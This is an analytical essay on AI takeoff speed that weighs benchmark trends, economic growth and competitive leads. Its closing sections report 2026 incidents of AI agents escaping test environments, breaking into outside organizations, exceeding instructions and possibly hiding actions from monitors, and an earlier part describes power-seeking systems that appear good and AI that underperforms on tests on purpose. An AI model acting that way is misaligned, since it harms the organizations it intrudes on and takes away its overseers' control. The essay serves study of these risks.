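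GPT-4 is harder to judge. It scores 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is less than two years of progress at 8 points a year. But the index's values before 2023 are very uncertain, and GPT-4's own score helped set the 8-point rate, so there is no reliable earlier trend to compare it with.

These calculations assume that a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat at any temperature, but a one-point gain might be a small improvement at one level and a huge one at another. He is right that this undermines precise claims about the speed of progress. But only a large distortion could hide a ten-year jump in the o1 figures. Even at the slowest earlier rate, each point between 130 and 137 would have to represent more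 than four times as much improvement as each point just below.

### Another bend in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the index, beating GPT-6 Astra's record of 169 from early September. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the score notable and above the trend for reasoning models, but also only one data point. A line rising 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5, which scored 162 in June, reaches about 168 by November, so Fable 5.2 is about five months ahead of that line.

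Stronger evidence of faster progress comes from inside Anthropic. METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after nearly three months of access to the company's data, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the assessment's main figures. On Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that using AI in research explained most of the difference. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

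Whether this looks like a one-time jump or a lasting speedup depends on which models are counted. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. But the models that Anthropic had not released continue along the steeper line, which rules out that reading. Naam suggests that part of the speedup came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which could explain why one company sped up when the frontier as a whole did not. The industry-wide index was roughly on its old trend until Astra, and it will take several more releases to show whether the frontier has sped up again.

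In late 2026 OpenAI published a different measure, the perplexity of its models, which shows how badly a model predicts the next word of a text after the first stage of training. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The Epoch index rose by nearly 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 because developers were improving what they did after that first stage. The pattern in perplexity may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it, since the company changed the way it splits text into units and had little unseen text to test on. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, much as he had argued in 2021.

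### The top of METR's scale

METR's measurements became less reliable just as the time horizons it measured were growing fastest. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The bottom of that range is the horizon of Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, so the apparent leap between the two models could be large or could be noise. Claude Mythos Preview was estimated at 16 hours or more that spring. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

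*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how fast this happened. In January Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. She had allowed for the trend to speed up, but it sped up more than she expected, so her large error does not imply a discontinuity.

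In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore more certain than any single horizon estimate. The reanalysis did not test for one possible error, which is that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

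The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. A system therefore needs little extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, and later models passed the top of it before the end of 2025. If progress were plotted by ability instead of minutes, the early gains would shrink and the later ones would not, so the bend would probably look sharper.

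Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR drew its human times from a small, unrepresentative group of people. Real work does look much harder than these tasks. Naam used figures from Google and from OpenAI, which he adjusted upwards, to estimate that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 30 to 40 times longer. The difference matters a great deal for how soon AI can replace people, but capability can still rise steadily from a low level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 35 percent. These gains were quick, but they came on tasks that AI could already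 complete some of the time.

METR updated its tests on 20 November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse where success takes judgement. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results.

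### From almost nothing to almost everything

Narrow tests produce much more dramatic charts. If a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, a system that gets each step right 70 percent of the time finishes the task about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03). If each new system makes about a third as many mistakes per step as the last, the next two finish it about 35 percent and 71 percent of the time.

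| Success on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Number of steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 3 percent | 0 percent | 2 |
| 90 percent | 35 percent | 0.003 percent | 7 |
| 97 percent | 74 percent | 5 percent | 23 |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 69 |

The improvement is the same size each time. It appears as steady exponential growth in the last column, which is a simple version of METR's time horizon. Someone who saw only the ten-step test would report a leap from 3 to 74 percent in two generations, followed by a slowdown, while someone who saw only the hundred-step test would think that nothing had happened until the third system. The example is fairly realistic, since METR found that AI agents often have more trouble stringing actions together than performing any single step. However, it underestimates a system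 that notices and corrects its own mistakes.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles released in March 2026, rose faster than on most tests. People can solve all of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model scored 0.5 percent when the test was released. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, so the 37-point difference between its two scores doesn't reflect progress over time.

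The rise on the standard harness looks much steadier when the scores are converted to the natural logarithm of the odds, as in Epoch's formula. The March score becomes −5.3, July's −0.8 and September's 0.5, a gain of about one unit a month throughout. ARC's score is not strictly a success rate, and three points make a weak trend, but a steady gain could have produced the whole rise. The scores also fit Christiano's claim that a weaker version comes first, since Opus 5 had reached about half the September score six weeks earlier. They don't show that AI as a whole improved as much. Over the same six months, the best score on the Epoch index rose by about 8 points.

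FrontierMath Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent 14 months later, as the news site QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Part of the rise came from a change in the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A correct solution gets no credit when the stored answer is wrong, so the old scores may have been too low. Because the two percentages come from different versions of the test, the difference between them is not a single measured gain.

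Even if the whole gain were real, it would not require a sudden step. Steady progress in the log-odds would give scores of about 5, 22, 59, 89 and 98 percent at equal intervals over the 14 months. But this curve would look the same whether AI mathematics was advancing at its usual pace or had sped up, because the test cannot measure progress outside its range. Lee suggests in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that fields were moving at different speeds. Epoch scored Astra at 170 on mathematics tests alone, a record, but at 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

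### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already debated sudden rises like this in 2022 and 2023. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), then improved sharply. If important abilities regularly appeared like this, the next model might do something dangerous that its predecessor showed no sign of.

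Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created most of these jumps. An arithmetic answer counts as right only if every digit is right, which is the ten-step example with fewer steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. When they used more test questions, smaller models that had originally scored zero did better than chance. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities they examined in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made smooth improvements in image-recognition systems look sudden by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

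Their reply explains why a chart can show a jump when the model has improved gradually. But people often have little use for a partial result. A calculator that gets most of the digits right is useless, and Wei argued in a later blog post that exact answers are what matter in arithmetic. Similarly, aircraft range increased steadily, but passengers benefited suddenly when planes could first cross the Atlantic non-stop.

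Later work found jumps that the scoring does not explain. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at the level of guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a threshold, and then improved, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave smaller models some extra training on a task and used the results to predict when models trained with up to four times as much computing power would acquire the ability without that training. So some abilities do appear at a threshold, and developers can sometimes predict it by testing smaller models, but a fourfold increase in computing power gives them only a short warning at the recent pace of spending.

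### Above the human range

These measures depend on people, which limits what they can show about more capable systems. METR measures its horizon in human time, but for its longest tasks it often had to estimate that time because nobody had completed them. The Epoch index can only separate two systems if at least one of them fails some questions. Both rely mainly on tasks with answers that someone can check, so an AI far better than any person at choosing research directions might score little higher than its rivals. METR's newest tests suggest that systems are weakest at judgement. Chess has an exact measure that doesn't stop at the human level, and chess programs kept improving on it without a large jump, but no such measure exists for general ability.

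The record also comes almost entirely from years when people did most of the work of improving AI. It can show that progress has been fairly smooth, but not whether Yudkowsky's threshold for rapid self-improvement exists. Test results also wouldn't reveal the full abilities of a system that deliberately did badly, as he expected a capable and hostile AI to do.

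## Has the economy shown the early acceleration that a slow takeoff predicts?

AI's test results have improved quickly and fairly steadily, but Christiano's 2018 forecast was also about the economy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he expected weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds powerful AGI. By late 2026, AI systems had attracted enormous investment and brought in a great deal of money, but world output was growing at about its usual rate.

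Christiano's test requires world output to double within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes average growth of about 19 percent a year. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put world growth at 3.3 percent in 2024 and forecast 3.2 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026. At that pace, output doubles in about 23 years.

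The slow-takeoff prediction remains untested because world output has never doubled within a year. A few years of ordinary growth wouldn't settle the question either. If output grew by 3 percent in both 2027 and 2028, it could still double over the four years from 2027 through 2030 by growing about 37 percent in each of the last two.

### How late the signal comes

The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI output accelerates until it exceeds all other output. Total growth barely changes until AI is about to dominate, so world output could change abruptly even if technical progress is slow.

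Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is the sum of what each produces. If AI output triples every year, the first annual doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do, because total output then grows from two units to four, with one from people and three from AI. Four years earlier AI produced almost nothing, so total output has slightly more than doubled over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow.

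The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. The table extends his model to other rates, assuming that human output keeps growing by 3 percent a year.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI's share of output when the first annual doubling begins | Growth in total output over the four years before | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 66 percent | 3.1-fold | slow |
| 3 | 49 percent | 2.2-fold | slow, just |
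| 4 | 33 percent | 1.7-fold | fast |
| 10 | 11 percent | 1.3-fold | fast |

The dividing line is about 3.2. Faster growth in AI can therefore make the economy fail a test for gradual change, even if AI output grows smoothly.

Even a takeoff that counts as slow gives little warning. If AI output triples every year, world growth is about 4, 6, 10, 23, 52 and 100 percent in the six years ending with the first annual doubling. The first two figures would not stand out, since the world economy grew by about 5.5 percent in 2006 and 2007 without a contribution from AI.

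When he wrote this reply, Christiano thought AI's economic output was more than tripling each year, and he raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. Nearly all of that probability was on cases that would barely count as fast. His estimate for a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky's side describes had fallen below 10 percent.

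He also thought his model left out an effect that would slow the takeoff. If AI and people are more productive together than apart, AI raises total output before it can replace anyone. He gave about a 30 percent chance that AI's trouble with long tasks would by itself make the takeoff clearly slow. Another reader argued that people would hold the machines back so much that the benefit of working together would be negligible.

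### Revenue, investment and output

American productivity has shown some signs of improvement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a long-run average of about 2 percent. Quarterly rates swing widely, so one quarter is weak evidence of a lasting change. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so even a lasting three-point rise in American productivity growth would add less than one percentage point to world growth.

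AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than the economy. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026) and had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (The Business Times, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Anthropic's was over $65 billion at the end of July, according to one unnamed source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

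The two companies' combined revenue was running at more than $100 billion a year, about a tenth of a percent of world output, which is well over $100 trillion. If AI output were a tenth of a percent of the total and tripled every year, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the next year and would take about six years to match what people produce. Either kind of takeoff would therefore produce an ordinary growth figure for 2026 at this stage. Revenue is only a rough stand-in for output, because it leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay and includes what the companies spend on computing.

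In 2023 Christiano guessed that large, general AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion within two or three more. If his guess for 2023 was about right, revenue grew roughly a hundredfold in three years, or more than fourfold a year. This supports his belief that AI would earn a great deal before it became overwhelming. But if AI output kept growing that fast until world output first doubled in a single year, the economy would not meet his test for a slow takeoff. Successful start-ups usually slow sharply after a burst of growth, so it would be more informative to see whether AI companies can keep more than doubling their revenue each year at their current size.

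Christiano also proposed a way to use revenue as evidence. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks AI's annual revenue before the takeoff will peak somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. AI revenue has passed $100 billion, which is four of the six steps, and on that view it had only a one-in-three chance of getting so far. A slow takeoff practically requires revenue to reach that level, so the odds should shift threefold towards slow. Someone who had put the chance of a fast takeoff at one in three would now put it at one in seven.

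One critic answered that his belief in a fast takeoff did not imply any particular income for ordinary software, much as conservation of energy does not determine how long a radioactive atom lasts. He expected AGI to need a different kind of system from today's language models. He added that the translation industry alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so anyone could have predicted that AI would earn more than $1 billion. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that ordinary AI will stall before it transforms the economy, and should say roughly where.

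Christiano's demand is reasonable, but the threefold shift comes entirely from spreading the probability evenly over the six steps. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky could imagine AI companions alone becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years. So current AI revenue is not very surprising on his view, and it would count heavily against him only if it reached the trillions.

Investment is closer to that level. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from about $410 billion in 2025. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that the trillions in investment and revenue that Christiano expected sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. The spending is the best economic evidence for Christiano so far, although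 some of it pays for things other than AI. The $315 billion increase would directly add at most about 0.3 percentage points to world growth, and less if it displaced other spending.

Among ordinary firms, AI is spreading more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or bought one subscription, so the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

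Even in software, where AI should help most, large gains on single tasks become much smaller gains in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

The first two figures could both be right. If writing code is 36 percent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while the rest stays the same, the whole job goes about 1.3 times as fast. The flat downloads suggest a further limit, since people may not want many more programs than they already have.

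### Kokotajlo's objection

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in 2020 that world output is the wrong thing to watch. He focused instead on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might depend on different AI abilities and take different lengths of time. He thought there was a good chance that the point of no return would come years before growth picked up.

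One of his reasons was that AI must do many jobs more cheaply than people to speed up the whole economy, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to direct a political faction. Another was that companies need years to design products and build factories, while Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring the few people warning about it. Governments in a cold war might also keep their best systems off the market, so those systems would never add much to output.

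Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent for upheaval that comes before faster growth. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thought it was already clear whose culture would prevail. World growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. If AI resembles a much faster Industrial Revolution, as Christiano had suggested, events as drastic as those conquests could come before any visible acceleration.

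Christiano answered that growth had been unusual well before 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 1500, already fast by the standards of earlier history, and by 0.39 percent a year over the next two centuries. He compared this, at modern speeds, to American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, with observers recognizing the change only near the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the precedent supported him less than he had thought. However, population is an imperfect guide to output, and even in Christiano's comparison, observers notice the change late.

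He also told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier ones, so companies could use each generation for months or years before a much better one arrived. The growth of AI revenue since then supports this argument for software that customers can buy online. It is weaker evidence about factories, medicine or construction, where a new system may be obsolete before anyone has a permit to use it.

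Kokotajlo described two cases in which the measure would mislead, in opposite directions. In one, useful AI spreads so slowly that a hostile system takes over first, and output growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent. The takeoff fails Christiano's test for a slow takeoff even though everyone has watched AI improve for years. In the other, a government puts the country's computing power into one enormous system, which outwits its opponents at once but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and a sudden loss of control counts as a slow takeoff.

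Kokotajlo wanted to judge takeoff by whether smaller failures come first, how much AI systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to what matters, but two observers could easily disagree about any of them.

Economic output is a useful measure because it is hard to game. Developers can train a system for a particular benchmark, but they cannot easily train it to raise world income, and customers who pay year after year have presumably found the product useful. Forecasters can also name the measure in advance. Christiano cared about AI revenue partly because a sceptic can dismiss each new ability, once it appears, as not real thinking.

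Revenue is still an imperfect measure because a company that uses its own AI internally may record no sale. For this reason, Christiano thought the cost of running AI might be a more reliable measure. The larger problem is that, although output can show that AI has transformed the economy, in the threefold model it gives only two or three years' warning beforehand.

### Why capable AI might leave growth unchanged

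Economists have found that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer raised output only after firms had reorganized around them, and sometimes lowered it at first because reorganizing is expensive. AI may be at the same early stage. In 2018 Christiano accepted that AI was slow to deploy, but he expected deployment to get faster as systems improved, until powerful AI could be deployed quickly.

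Better technology doesn't shorten the delays that Yudkowsky blamed on law and habit. Flawless AI translation, for example, would not remove the barriers to trade and migration that have nothing to do with language. Astral Codex Ten reports that he has seriously said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

Slow adoption is the explanation that would most weaken the 2018 view. If firms take ten years to adopt each new kind of AI, but AI goes from useful to overwhelming in three, the economy will still look ordinary when the overwhelming system arrives. Christiano would then be wrong about what people see first, even if the technology had progressed continuously. The same would be true if companies kept their strongest systems for their own research.

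Tasks that still need people are much less of a problem for Christiano's view. He would expect a gap between coding and releases in software while AI and people work together, and he thought this mix made a slow takeoff more likely. The gap would count against his view only if AI took over the last of those tasks all at once.

Economic statistics also leave out some of AI's benefits, including free services and the time people save on errands. This would make the four-year test harder to apply, but it would not be evidence against gradual progress. It also cannot explain much of the lack of visible acceleration so far. To report 3 percent growth when the true figure was 19 percent, statisticians would have to miss more than $16 trillion of new output every year, about 160 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

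AI may also be less capable at real work than its test scores suggest. Naam's estimates from Google and OpenAI support this, as do METR's findings about tasks that need judgement. If so, the systems of 2026 are earlier in the sequence than their scores imply, and the 2018 view predicts their modest effect on output. Yudkowsky predicts it too, since he expects AI to change little until it crosses a threshold. The two views could be told apart if AI could do most paid work unaided, and more cheaply than people, while world growth stayed near 3 percent. That would be strong evidence against Christiano's claim about the economy, but the 2026 figures don't show that AI has reached that point.

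## Does a continuous takeoff leave time to react and keep power spread out?

Hanson thought most work on AI safety could wait, because gradual progress would let rivals keep up with any leader and let people fix problems while they were small. Christiano agreed that progress would come in small steps, but not that safety work could wait. He wrote in 2018 that a slow takeoff would make it obvious that AI was about to transform the world, and would give policymakers time to respond. But he expected all this to take only a few years, and thought people could easily fail if they had not prepared.

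### What a six-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose two companies improve their AI along the same path, one six months behind the other. If the amount of useful work their systems can do doubles every T months, the leader's system can do 2^(6/T) times as much as the other's.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in a six-month lead | Leader's advantage | Time a rival needs to cover one doubling |
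|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.25 | 1.2-fold | 24 months |
| 6 months | 1 | 2-fold | 6 months |
| 2 months | 3 | 8-fold | 2 months |

In the bottom row, the rival is still six months behind, but the leader is eight times as capable. By the time the rival reaches the leader's present level, the leader's capability will have grown another eightfold.

Christiano has compared the future to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a 12-month lead equals 10 to 100 years of ordinary technological lead. He agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up. He thought a company was much less likely to gain such a lead.

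In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. America's new nuclear-armed submarines deter attack because they are hard to find, but before the last of the twelve planned boats first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that boat's service. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, but the navy's plans could fail without a sudden breakthrough.

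### Can the leader keep its lead?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain the power to dominate the world even if Christiano was right about gradual progress. He put the chance at 30 percent or more.

His argument began with the history of war. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and later ships soon outclassed those steamships. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. The Germany of 1939, for example, would probably have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a conqueror would need a lead of only about four months to three years, and technology companies often have leads that long.

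Nobody can check the results of these imaginary wars, and Kokotajlo admitted he was no historian. No country in that period got 30 years ahead of all its rivals. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. Hanson had relied on leaks like these when he argued that rivals would keep up. Kokotajlo replied that one company can keep secrets better than a whole economy, and that spies would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because AI research did. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the Americans. The leader also would not have to out-invent everyone else combined, because it could use their published ideas as well as its own secret ones.

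Christiano had three replies. He thought AI progress depended mostly on computing power, energy, data and other software, and less on brilliant ideas that a company could hide. He also thought that companies use each other's private innovations by trading, so a company that refused to trade would lose access to them. And in an economy growing that fast, a company that sold nothing for several years would end up poor compared with companies that kept selling.

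These are good arguments against complete secrecy, but a company can sell the use of a system without revealing how it works. One reader pointed out that Google does this with its search engine. AI companies that offer their models only over the internet do the same. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax the booming economy and spend the money on a secret project, which would never have to sell anything.

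Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his own argument that his critics had missed. He had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were a lead in time. He compared two rival projects to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the time between them stays at three seconds. Public ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides most of their acceleration. The distance then barely changes, so the second car covers it in less and less time.

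A leader might start three years ahead while almost all progress comes from public research. If that research becomes ten times faster, rivals can catch up to the leader's starting point in less than four months. By Kokotajlo's own rule, the leader would still need a three-year lead at the new speed. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought the danger was greater than in earlier industrial history.

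Whether a company's lead, measured in time, stays the same therefore depends on how much of its progress comes from its own private work. Public research matters less if AI systems inside a company do most of its research and the company doesn't release the best ones. Kokotajlo guessed that a company with 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. He thought it could gain control of its government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks rather than war, and that the company's own AI systems might already control it.

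In November 2026 Anthropic's best released model was five points ahead of OpenAI's earlier record on the Epoch index, or about four months of progress at the recent pace. That is near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, so a lead that short would be enough only if technology were advancing about 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. Nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased systems are.

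### What rivals might do

The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that even a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because it could be the difference between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as an example of the view that the first country to build powerful AI might dominate the rest permanently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this view. If progress is continuous, no single step may give a decisive advantage, and military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones. Even if software improves eightfold in six months, factories can't build eight times as many drones in that time.

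The leader might not need many weapons if it could make a temporary advantage permanent in other ways. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a country or company might secure rare minerals, semiconductor materials or the best sites for power generation before others realized how important they were. The same paper warns that if America were clearly pulling away, China might use force to stop it before it was too late. Gradual progress makes such an attack more likely in one respect, because a rival that sees the gap widening has time to act.

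The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff would probably leave many powerful actors, since the developer would sell copies of its system and competitors would have time to catch up. This could preserve something like the existing balance of power and make a single faulty AI less dangerous. But they were not sure a slow takeoff would be better overall, because a careful developer would have to compete with careless ones, making it harder to adopt safety measures that slow its system down.

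### Losing control without a jump

Christiano worried less about one company winning than about people as a whole losing. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people could lose if nobody learns how to make AI systems reliably try to do what people want.

The first comes from training AI on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented crime. If powerful AI works to reduce the number of reports, it may discourage complaints, hide failures and make people feel safer than they are. Companies that use AI to maximize profit may manipulate customers and regulators. People correct some of these problems, but as the systems get more complicated, people need AI to find the problems too. Because people do get richer for a while, there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone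 wrong. A country that tries to stop falls behind those that don't.

The second begins with AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards systems that behave well, but a system that seeks power also benefits from behaving well until it no longer depends on people's approval. Testing for good behaviour may therefore select for systems that are better at appearing good. Some would fail visibly, as when an automated company runs off with its customers' money. Eventually a war, cyberattack or natural disaster might cause many systems to fail at once, when people rely on them too much to recover.

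Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers could stop them from taking the work back.

Christiano's account directly challenges Hanson's view that law and competition would keep bad AI managers in check, because in it AI also does much of the work of the courts, regulators and police. Carl Shulman commented that readers might wrongly imagine a future without violence, when AI systems in that position would also control the armies. Christiano's account is weaker as a prediction than as an objection to Hanson. He said that any precise story of catastrophe was very unlikely to come true, and he had no estimate of how often training would produce systems that seek power. But a takeover of this kind needs no leap in ability and no single winner, so Hanson's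 arguments against both do not rule it out.

### The warnings of 2026

A continuous takeoff should produce small failures before large ones. The small failures help only if people notice them and have time to act. Safety researchers might get much more done in a year if AI helped them, provided they could trust its work. Legislatures and treaty negotiators are unlikely to speed up as much. Yudkowsky doubted that people would react well to warnings, and pointed out that rich countries had not rushed to build more vaccine factories during the Covid pandemic. He predicted that if a company saw worrying signs and held back, another would go ahead.

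In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the break-in happened between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. OpenAI said the agents had been trying to solve the test. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and that Anthropic had found three cases of its own models gaining unauthorized access to real organizations during tests.

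Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training and moving resources to safety. In September another of its models gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July were insufficient. That week OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

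These incidents support Christiano's expectation that weaker systems would fail before stronger ones, and in ways people could survive. The July break-in also resembles his first kind of failure, since the agents were trying to get a good test result by means nobody wanted. But the incidents do not refute Yudkowsky, since the hostile AI he feared would hide its aims and not show up in a record of clumsy failures.

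The warnings changed OpenAI's security practices. It barred internet access during training, used teams of AI agents to search for weaknesses, and told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. It also let the safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

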